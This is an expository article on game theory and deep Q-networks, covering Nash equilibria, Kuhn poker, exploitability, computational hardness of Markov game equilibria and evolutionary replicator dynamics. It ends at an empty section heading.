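# Deep Q-networks for finding equilibria in sequential multi-agent games

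## Games, equilibria and deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error to predict the long-run reward from each action available to an agent. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method for video games in which a single agent plays against a fixed program. Researchers have since tried it on games in which several agents learn at once. The usual goal in these games is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

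The subject combines game theory and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, game theory describes what a rational outcome would be, and reinforcement learning describes a procedure that might reach one. The practical interest is mostly in sequential games, where players make several moves in succession, often without seeing everything the others know. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give airport security, energy trading and traffic control as examples.

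### Matrix games and Nash equilibrium

In a matrix game, also called a normal-form game, each player chooses one action, all of them choose at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. If the winner takes 1 from the loser and a tie pays nothing, the player who picks the row receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
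| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The player who picks the column receives the same numbers with the sign reversed. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero; a general-sum game has no such restriction.

A strategy, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, gives the probability of each action. A deterministic strategy puts all the probability on one action, and a mixed strategy spreads it over several. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then rock earns 0 on average, paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, and scissors earns −½ + ¼ = −¼. The best response, the strategy that earns the most on average against this opponent, is to play paper every time. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn, so it can't earn more than the best of them. Some deterministic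 strategy is therefore always a best response to a fixed opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium, since a player who isn't winning would switch. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose uniformly at random, because every action earns 0 on average against a uniform opponent. For the same reason, a player facing a uniform opponent has no incentive to mix in equal proportions, or to mix at all. The equilibrium requires equal proportions only because the opponent could exploit any others. If one player favoured rock, for example, the other could profit by playing paper.

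In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the best possible worst-case return, as Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) note in *OpenSpiel*, which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses uniformly at random has an expected return of 0 against any opponent. With more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, an equilibrium strategy loses this guarantee, and equilibria become much harder to compute.

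### Two models of a sequential game

The first model is the game tree, or extensive-form game. Lanctot and colleagues build it from histories, which are full sequences of actions since the start of play. An imaginary player called chance takes some of these actions, such as shuffling the cards or rolling the dice. Each history that ends the game gives every player a payoff. An information state groups the histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart, so it represents everything that player knows at that point. A strategy in a game tree assigns probabilities to the actions at each of the player's information states. Chess, unlike poker, has perfect information, which means that every information state contains exactly one history.

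Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is about the smallest poker game that rewards bluffing. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets 1. After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also check, in which case the higher card wins the pot of 2, or bet 1, in which case the first player must fold or call because raises are not allowed.

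If the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the opponent could hold either the jack or the king, and both histories belong to the same information state. Each player has six information states, one for each of the three cards in each of two situations. The first player decides at the opening and again after a check and a bet, while the second player decides after either a check or a bet.

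Kuhn poker also has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, and a short calculation indicates why. Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and then faces a bet. The second player is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king. At equilibrium, the second player always bets the king here and bets the jack one time in three. After a bet, the second player therefore holds the king with probability ¾ and the jack with probability ¼. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of ½ − 1½ = −1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed with the jack more often, the first player would always call with the queen. If the second player never bluffed, the first player would always fold the queen, and bluffing would become profitable. When both players follow equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 per hand.

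Most theory for game trees assumes perfect recall, meaning that a player's information state determines the whole sequence of that player's earlier information states and actions. In Kuhn poker, this only requires the first player, when facing a bet, to remember their card and that they checked. The assumption matters more when a learning algorithm is involved.

A tree can also represent simultaneous moves. Lanctot and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the first player writes down a choice and lays the paper face down, and then the second player does the same. The second player can't see the first choice, so all three possible histories belong to a single information state, and the game is strategically the same as when both players move at once.

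The second model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which moves between states instead of branching into a tree. In each state, all players choose actions at once. Their joint action determines each player's immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each player tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Littman (1994) brought the model into reinforcement learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because the standard model, the Markov decision process, allows only one adaptive agent. A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one player, and a matrix game is a Markov game with one state and one step.

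In a turn-based Markov game, only one player has a real choice in each state, and every other player has a single dummy action, "pass". Board games fit this form. In the basic model every player sees the current state, so it suits games without hidden information. Games with hidden cards need to be modeled as a game tree instead.

### How far from equilibrium

Learning algorithms rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of distance. Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for the first player's expected payoff when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and u₂(π₁, π₂) for the second player's. Let b₁ be a best response to π₂, and b₂ a best response to π₁. What each player could gain by deviating alone is

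δ₁ = u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)

δ₂ = u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π₁, π₂)

Neither number can be negative, since a player always has the option of staying put, and both are zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum of the gains NashConv and, in two-player zero-sum games, define exploitability as half of it:

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2 = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)] / 2

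The second equality holds because the two payoffs under the current strategies add up to zero. This leaves the average payoff of two best-responding opponents, one against each strategy.

If two players both always play rock, each could switch to paper and win 1 instead of 0, so exploitability is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, the highest value possible in this game. If both play uniformly at random, no reply earns more than 0, and exploitability is 0. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) defines the exploitability of a single strategy as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its worst-case opponent. For always playing rock, this gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

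Papers define exploitability differently, so comparing their numbers without checking the formulas can lead to errors. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum of the players' gains from switching without halving it, so the always-rock pair would score 2. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on attempts to reproduce published results, had to convert figures because the original works might use either the sum or half of it. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) instead takes the largest of the players' individual exploitabilities. This maximum is not a fixed multiple of the other two measures. If one player always plays rock and the other plays uniformly, only the uniform player can gain by switching, so the sum is 1,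 half the sum is ½, and the maximum is 1.

### Q-learning

Q-learning addresses the one-player problem. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

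The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves toward this target. The target combines one observed reward with the agent's current estimate of the rewards that follow. Using an existing estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. The agent learns from sampled experience and needs no model of the environment.

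In an example from Garrido-Merchán, an agent stands one step from the end of a corridor. A step towards the end succeeds with probability 0.8, earns a reward of 1 and finishes the task; otherwise the agent stays where it is and receives nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. After a success the target is 1, and after a failure it is 0.9 times the agent's current estimate Q. The estimate stops drifting when it equals the average target, so Q = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q, which gives Q ≈ 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 one cell further back, because information about the reward reaches earlier cells through the maximum in the target.

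In a game with several players, s is the learner's own information state, and s′ is the next one at which the learner must act. The learner treats the opponents' moves in between as part of the environment. In most card and board games the reward is zero until the last move, so the learner can only learn the value of its early moves through repeated updates that use the value of s′ to estimate the value of acting in s.

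### What a deep Q-network adds

A table of Q-values needs a separate entry for every state and action, and what is learned about one state doesn't carry over to similar ones. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network. Mnih and colleagues trained a network that took the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and produced one value for each possible action. With the same architecture and settings for every game, it beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

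Training a network on its own stream of experience is difficult for two reasons. Successive frames are nearly identical, whereas standard training methods assume independent samples. The agent's behaviour also affects its training data, which in turn affects its behaviour. If the agent prefers to move left, it sees mostly the left side of the screen and trains mostly on that. Mnih and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a replay memory, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). Their memory covered the latest million frames, and each training step drew 32 transitions from it at random. The network thus trains on a mix of its recent behaviours and can use each experience in many updates. Q-learning can learn from these old transitions because its target uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next.

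The other stabilising part is the target network. Training moves the network's prediction towards a target by reducing the squared difference between them, but in the 2013 algorithm the same network produced both numbers, so each adjustment also moved the target. Later versions compute the target from an older copy of the network, which stays frozen for an interval before the algorithm refreshes it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this arrangement and a remaining flaw, which is that a DQN tends to overestimate the values of actions because taking the maximum of imperfect estimates favours those that err upward. The common remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and the frozen copy to evaluate it. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two value functions, using each to evaluate the other's choices, which reduced overestimation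 and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. The flaw deserves attention in games because a mixed equilibrium makes several actions equally good, and when true values tie, the highest estimate is the one with the most positive error.

Finally, the agent has to try actions that it does not currently rate highly. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it at 0.1 for the rest of training.

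### From one learner to several

A classical theorem guarantees that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. The theorem needs a fixed environment: the same action in the same state must always lead to the same probabilities of reward and next state. Otherwise the average target keeps moving, and the estimates have no fixed quantity to settle on. (A neural network gives up the guarantee even in a fixed environment, as Mnih and colleagues acknowledged, though replay helps in practice.)

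Opponents who never change their strategies satisfy the condition. Their moves have constant probabilities, like the shuffle of a deck, and perfect recall ensures that the learner's information state records everything the learner has seen and done. The learner's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal strategy is a best response to those opponents. The condition fails once the opponents learn too. In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper is worth 1 against an opponent who always plays rock, but −1 once that opponent switches to scissors. Littman pointed out in 1994 that the one-agent model treats other agents as part of the environment and so assumes their behaviour is fixed. Garrido-Merchán likewise considers the model correct for frozen opponents but incorrect for a training run in which everyone is changing.

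Even if every value were exactly right, a greedy DQN would have another problem. It picks the action with the highest value, so its strategy is deterministic. This does no harm for a single agent in a fixed environment because, as rock-paper-scissors showed, some deterministic strategy is always a best response. But Heinrich and Silver stress that games with hidden information generally require randomisation. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, the correct value of all three actions is 0, and these values don't show that each action should be played with probability one third. The network will break the tie somehow, perhaps in favour of rock, and end up with a strategy as exploitable as any in the game.

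A DQN's random exploration barely helps, because it is unrelated to the randomness that an equilibrium requires. With ε = 0.1, an agent whose greedy action is rock plays rock about 93% of the time and each of the other actions about 3%. An opponent who always plays paper still wins an average of 0.9 per round.

A DQN can be used in a game in two basic ways, both of which Lanctot and colleagues built into their library. The first is to train it against a fixed set of opponents, where it approximates a best response. The second is independent learning, in which every player runs its own DQN and treats the other players as part of the environment. Independent learning is a form of self-play, the general name for training in which agents generate their experience by playing themselves, copies of themselves or fellow learners. In an equilibrium, however, every player's strategy must be a best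 response to the others', and the strategies usually have to be mixed. Checking for an equilibrium is also difficult, because calculating exploitability exactly requires traversing the whole game tree, and *Approximate exploitability* puts the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁶⁰. Can agents that learn action values by playing each other reach an equilibrium, and how can we check whether they have?

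## Why sequential games are harder to solve than matrix games

If an equilibrium is hard to compute even when the rules of the game are fully known, it is also hard to learn. Anyone who knows the rules can simulate the game and run a learning algorithm on the simulation, so an efficient learning algorithm would also be an efficient way to compute an equilibrium.

Sequential games are harder to solve than matrix games in three ways. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of decision points. A weaker kind of equilibrium that is easy to compute in matrix games can become intractable to compute in sequential games. An equilibrium may also include senseless behaviour at decision points that play never reaches.

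### Too many strategies to list

Any game tree has an equivalent matrix game, in which each player chooses in advance an action for every information state they might face. This deterministic plan is called a pure strategy, and the two players' plans together determine the expected payoffs. A player with k information states and b actions at each has b^k pure strategies. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information states with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies per player and a table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. With thirty such information states, each player would have over a billion pure strategies.

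Some of the 64 plans are duplicates. If the first player plans to bet the king, their planned response to a bet after checking the king is never used. For each card, only three plans differ in practice (bet, check and fold to a bet, or check and call a bet), which makes 3³ = 27 in total. The count still grows exponentially with the number of ranks, and a deck with thirteen ranks would give 3¹³, or about 1.6 million.

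### The sequence form

The table is so large because it lists every complete plan separately, although the result of a hand depends only on the few actions that the players actually take. The sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel developed for computation in 1996, avoids this. A sequence is a list of one player's actions up to some point and the information states where the player took them. In Kuhn poker, the first player has four sequences for each card: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. The second player also has four for each card, which are to check or bet after a check, and to fold or call after a bet. Garrido-Merchán counts 13 sequences for each player, including the empty sequence.

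Each sequence gets a weight x, the product of the player's own probabilities for the actions in it. Suppose the first player always checks the queen and calls a later bet one time in three. Then "check" has weight 1, "check then call" has weight 1/3 and "check then fold" has weight 2/3. For every card, the weights must satisfy

x(check) + x(bet) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

Any non-negative weights that satisfy these equations describe a strategy. Dividing x(check, call) by x(check), for example, recovers the probability of calling.

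The weights make the expected payoff linear. The probability that a hand ends in a particular way is the chance of the deal times the first player's weight times the second player's weight. With ordinary probabilities, the payoff would contain products of the first player's own choices, such as the probability of checking times the probability of calling. The payoff table now has 13 × 13 cells, but only 30 are non-zero, one for each combination of the six deals and the five ways the betting can end.

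Now suppose the first player commits to a set of weights and the second player responds as well as possible. At each information state I, the second player takes whichever action a leaves the first player with less. Let R(I, a) be the contribution to the first player's expected payoff from hands that reach I and continue with a. It is linear in the first player's weights. The most that the first player can guarantee is then the solution of a linear program:

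maximise the sum of v(I) over the second player's information states I

subject to v(I) ≤ R(I, a) for every I and every action a,

together with the equations for the weights. If the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the opponent has the jack or the king, and each of those deals has probability 1/6. So

R(I, fold) = [x(jack, bet) + x(king, bet)] / 6

R(I, call) = [−2 x(jack, bet) + 2 x(king, bet)] / 6

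The two are equal when the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack, and every equilibrium of Kuhn poker has this ratio. In the equilibrium at one extreme, the first player never bets, always calls with the king, calls with the queen a third of the time and folds the jack. The values v(I) after a check are then 1/3 when the second player holds the jack, 0 for the queen and −7/18 for the king. The states after a bet contribute nothing, so the total is −1/18, which is the first player's average payoff at equilibrium.

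When the second player acts more than once per hand, the constraints for earlier information states include the values of later ones, but the program's size still grows linearly with the size of the tree. The program depends on perfect recall and zero-sum payoffs.

Perfect recall matters because the equations assume that exactly one sequence of the player's own actions leads to each information state. A player who chooses left or right twice, and has forgotten the first choice by the second, can still toss one coin before the game to go left both times or right both times with equal probability. Randomising separately at each decision can't achieve this, because independent choices sometimes differ. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this difference between the two methods disappears under perfect recall. Without perfect recall, according to Garrido-Merchán, even deciding whether a player can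 guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. He also points out that perfect recall depends on how the agent is built. A network lacks it if it sees only the current observation or if its memory is shorter than the episode.

The program relies on the payoffs being zero-sum, so that the second player's best action is the one that leaves the first player with the least. In a general-sum game, the second player has separate interests, and the equilibrium conditions become a linear complementarity problem, which requires certain products of variables to equal zero. Lemke's algorithm solves such problems, but not in polynomial time.

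Even where the linear program applies, it is as large as the tree, and trees grow quickly. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a single agent with two actions and two possible observations per step has about a million histories of length ten, and that the number of deterministic strategies has more than 105,000 digits. The sequence form avoids listing the strategies but not the histories, so researchers use sampling and neural networks for large games.

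### Correlated equilibria in matrix games

Some matrix games are also hard to solve. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum matrix game is PPAD-complete, even with two players. The class PPAD is defined by a problem called End of the Line, which concerns a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Two small circuits compute the next and the previous vertex. Given a vertex where a path starts, the task is to find another vertex where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because every path has two ends, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as End of the Line, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

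In *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is PPAD-complete, as it is for matrix games. By this measure Markov games are no harder than matrix games, even though the number of deterministic strategies per player grows exponentially with the number of states. Markov games are harder when players may coordinate.

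Suppose two drivers reach a crossing, and each can go or wait. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, both get −10. A traffic light picks one driver at random to go, so each earns ½ on average. A driver who ignored the light and always went would earn ½ − 5 = −4½, and one who always waited would earn 0. Neither gains by committing to a fixed action, which makes the light's distribution over pairs of actions a coarse correlated equilibrium. In general, a distribution σ over joint actions is one if, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

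Σ σ(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ σ(a) uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)

where the sums run over joint actions a, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' part of a. These inequalities are linear in σ, so a linear program finds a solution in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy the same inequalities, but the players must also randomise independently. This makes σ(a) a product of the players' separate probabilities, and the problem is no longer linear.

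### How turn-taking removes the benefit of coordination

In Markov games, the natural counterpart to a matrix game's coarse correlated equilibrium is a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium. It assigns each state a distribution over joint actions, which the players use whenever they reach that state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that even approximating such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The problem remains hard with only two players, who take turns, and a discount factor of ½.

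In each state of a turn-based game, only one player has a real choice, so a distribution over joint actions is just a distribution over that player's actions. The light at the crossing helped by linking two simultaneous choices, but here there is no second choice to link. The players also cannot coordinate across states, because the distribution may depend only on the current state. Every correlated strategy is therefore equivalent to a pair of independent strategies, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

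The proof that the Nash equilibrium is hard to find starts from generalised circuits, which are networks of variables between 0 and 1. Each gate ties one variable to others, for example by requiring z to be close to x + y, or close to 1 if x is clearly smaller than y. The wires can form loops, so there may be no order in which to compute the values. Daskalakis and colleagues turn each variable into the probability that a player takes one of two actions in a certain state. They build each gate from a few states whose rewards and transitions give some player a reason to deviate whenever the gate's condition fails. Any equilibrium of the game therefore gives a solution to the circuit.

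Whether these hardness results require a conjecture depends on how an approximate equilibrium is defined. In a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whichever state play starts in. Daskalakis and colleagues proved, without assuming a conjecture, that finding one is PPAD-hard for some fixed ε. The weaker notion limits only the average gain over a random starting state. This average can be small even when the gain is large in a few states, which correspond to broken gates in the circuit. If the starting state is equally likely to be any of S states, requiring an average gain of at most c/S guarantees a gain of at most c in each state. Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness at that accuracy too, also without a conjecture. For the weaker notion at a fixed accuracy, they had to assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

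Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, state the conjecture that, for some constants ε and δ above zero, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of a circuit's gates to within an error of ε. They also found limits on these constants. If every gate must be satisfied, the problem is PPAD-complete for any fixed ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for ε of 1/6 or more. If more than a fifth of the gates may fail, it is solvable in polynomial time for every fixed positive ε.

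OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means translating a problem into a circuit barely increases its size. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the original conjecture included this requirement, while hardness results like those for Markov games need only a polynomial-time translation. If OpenAI's proof is correct, the fixed-accuracy result for the weaker notion holds without assumptions, as the result for perfect equilibria already does.

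Markov games and matrix games also differ in difficulty at a fixed accuracy when players can't coordinate at all. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites algorithms that find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a matrix game in quasipolynomial time for a fixed accuracy ε and a fixed number of players. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If turn-based Markov games had such an algorithm at every fixed accuracy, every problem in PPAD could be solved in quasipolynomial time.

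Lower bounds that nearly match these algorithms, such as those in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), assume that End of the Line takes close to exponential time. This differs from the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the logic problem 3-SAT, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. PPAD-hardness needs neither assumption. It means that a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD.

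### Games with a single controller

The proof uses turn-taking to rule out coordination, but the problem is also hard without turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) studies games in which both players' actions affect the rewards in every state, but only one player, the controller, affects which state comes next. The players can coordinate, and the paper gives an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not even approximately a Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete, even with two players who have two actions each.

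The hard part of the proof was reading a circuit's values off a strategy in which the players' choices may be correlated. Farina and colleagues reward the other player for matching the controller's action. If the controller almost always takes action 1, the other player could almost always match it by committing to action 1. At equilibrium, the other player must therefore already match almost always, so it must also take action 1 almost always. This lets the players copy a value from one to the other, however their choices are correlated. Differences in the controller's future rewards then push its probabilities close to 0 or 1, as the gates require. As with turn-based games, the result at a fixed accuracy is unconditional for perfect equilibria but uses the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture for average gains.

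Small changes make the problem easy again. If the controller has no influence on the rewards, the other player can solve each state separately, and the controller then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In single-controller games, efficient learning procedures also find coarse correlated equilibria in which the players draw a shared random number before the game and use it to choose a complete strategy for each of them. These equilibria aren't Markov strategies, because the shared number links what happens in different states.

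### Backward induction

A more general approach is to let strategies depend on the number of steps played. With a discount factor γ, distant rewards hardly count, so the players can stop planning after H = log(1/ε) / (1 − γ) steps and lose at most about ε. For γ = ½ and ε = 0.01, ten steps are enough.

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At step H, each state is a matrix game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards. A linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff under that equilibrium becomes the state's value for that player. At step H − 1, each state is again a matrix game, whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving the whole game back to step 1 takes one linear program per state and step, or S × H in all. A turn-based game needs no linear programs, because the player to move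 can choose the action with the highest value.

The games that Daskalakis and colleagues proved hard become easy to solve once strategies may vary over time. Suppose the first player, in state s, wants to match the second player's later action in state t, while the second player, in t, wants to differ from the first player's next action in s. Stationary strategies must include a mixture that satisfies both players at once. If strategies may vary by step, the first player's choice at step 5 depends on the second player's choice at step 6, which depends on the first player's choice at step 7, and so on to the horizon, where the chain ends.

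A DQN whose input leaves out the step number produces the same values whenever a state recurs, so it can only represent a stationary strategy. This restriction does no harm in a game tree with perfect recall, because a player never meets the same information state twice in one play. These hardness results therefore do not apply to a hand of poker.

Backward induction requires knowing the game's rewards and transitions. For players who must learn these by playing, Daskalakis and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with step-dependent strategies. The number of games it needs is proportional to the largest number of actions any one player has, whereas earlier methods with Markov strategies needed a number exponential in the number of players. But the bound also grows with the tenth power of the horizon, so the result shows that efficient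 learning is possible in principle but does not provide a practical method.

### Decision points that play never reaches

In a matrix game, each player makes one choice, and that choice affects the outcome. A strategy for a sequential game also specifies what a player would do in situations that may never arise, and a Nash equilibrium restricts behaviour little in those situations.

Suppose one player offers to divide ten coins either 5–5 or 8–2 in their own favour, and the other player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player offers 5–5, and the second plans to accept 5–5 but reject 8–2. If the first player switched to 8–2, their payoff would drop from 5 to 0. The second player can't gain by changing their response to 8–2, because that offer never comes. Yet if it did come, they would lose two coins by rejecting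 it. Game theorists call the plan to reject 8–2 an incredible threat. The entry game, in which an established firm threatens a newcomer with a price war, has the same structure.

Subgame perfection excludes these threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame (a part of the tree that could be a game on its own), including subgames that play never reaches. With perfect information, backward induction finds such an equilibrium. The second player accepts 8–2 because 2 is better than 0, and the first player anticipates this and offers it.

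The problem also arises in two-player zero-sum games, in a milder form. If perfect play in a board game leads to a draw, a strategy that guarantees a draw can be part of a Nash equilibrium. After the opponent blunders, the same strategy might pass up a win and play for the draw, but its exploitability is still zero. Agents that learn from their own games are especially prone to this mistake because they get little experience in positions that both sides normally avoid.

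Hidden information makes it harder to exclude bad play at points that an equilibrium never reaches. A subgame has to start at a point where the player to move knows the exact history, and it can't split an information state. In Kuhn poker no point after the deal qualifies, so the only subgame is the whole game and subgame perfection excludes no equilibria. In the equilibrium where the first player never bets, the second player must still be ready to call a bet with the queen exactly one time in three. Calling less often would make it profitable to bluff with the jack, and calling more often would make it profitable to bet the king. Calling with this probability is rational only if the second player believes that the bettor holds the king with probability ¾. But that belief can't be calculated from the strategies, because they give a bet probability zero. Sequential equilibrium, which David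 Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, therefore makes the players' beliefs part of the solution and requires them to be consistent with the strategies.

### What remains tractable

Two-player zero-sum games are the main tractable class. Game trees with perfect recall can be solved using the sequence form. For Markov games, one can start from any guess at each state's value, solve the resulting matrix game in every state by linear programming, and use the solutions as the next guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so about 44 sweeps are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold at γ = 0.9, and about 460 at γ = 0.99. Computing the values exactly is harder. Garrido-Merchán's November 2026 survey lists no polynomial-time algorithm even for turn-based games, although the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic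 games and two related classes.

Coordination also brings no advantage in two-player zero-sum games, but there it helps that correlated equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria, because an algorithm for finding coarse correlated equilibria also finds Nash equilibria. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023) give a short proof in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*. They start from a coarse correlated equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, then have each player keep their own part of the strategy but randomise independently. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the new expected payoff is within ε of the old one, so no player can now gain more than 2ε by deviating.

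Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games, because adding a third player who makes no choices and absorbs the others' gains and losses turns any two-player general-sum game into a zero-sum one. Kalogiannis and Panageas therefore also assume that each player's reward is a sum of separate two-player games against neighbours in a network, and that a single player controls the transition in each state. With these assumptions and rewards that add up to zero across all players, they compute an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players. They also show that their argument fails if two players share control of a state.

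Outside these classes, the hardness results concern the worst case. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that if PPAD contains any problem without a polynomial-time algorithm, then for every polynomial-time algorithm there are infinitely many two-player games in which it fails to approximate a Nash equilibrium closely. Those games may be rare, and the ones in the proofs encode circuits that would not arise in an auction or a card game. A general-sum game with a few dozen states may be easy to solve. By contrast, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em belongs to a tractable class because it is zero-sum and has perfect recall, but its linear program is far too large to write down.

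## The evolutionary approach and where it stops working

Evolutionary game theory needs much less information than linear programming and backward induction, which require a full description of the game. It studies large populations whose members know nothing about the game and in which strategies that earn more become more common. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* recounts that Nash suggested this reading of his equilibrium in his 1950 thesis, in which players would only have to gather evidence about which strategies do better. The approach works well on many matrix games, but in a sequential game it can settle on threats that no player would want to carry out, because selection acts only on decisions that players actually face.

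### Replicator dynamics

Suppose the members of a large population meet at random to play a matrix game, and each member always uses the same action. Let xᵢ be the share that uses action i, uᵢ the average payoff of that action against the current population, and ū the average payoff of all members. The replicator dynamics are

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where xᵢ′ is the rate at which xᵢ changes. An action that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less dies out.

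A stable rest point of this equation has to be a Nash equilibrium. If some unused action earned more than the average, a few members who tried it would multiply, and the population would move away. The converse is false, because some Nash equilibria are unstable. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes a stricter condition that guarantees stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no newcomer strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself, and if, when a newcomer earns the same, the original strategy earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. A small group of newcomers then always shrinks.

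In the hawk–dove game, the dynamics converge to a mixed equilibrium. Two doves get 1 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0, and two hawks get −1 each. If a share h of the population plays hawk, hawks earn 2 − 3h on average and doves earn 1 − h, so h′ = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). The share of hawks rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium.

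In most games the players have different roles, so each role needs its own population, which can change the result. If hawks and doves meet only members of another population, the half-and-half point is unstable. A slight excess of hawks in one population favours doves in the other, and the imbalance grows until one is all hawks and the other all doves. According to *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), a single population typically converges to mixed equilibria, whereas two populations converge only to strict ones, in which any player who switched would do worse. Strict equilibria are scarce in sequential games because, when play never reaches some decision point, the player who would move there can change plans without doing worse.

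### Learners that follow the same equation

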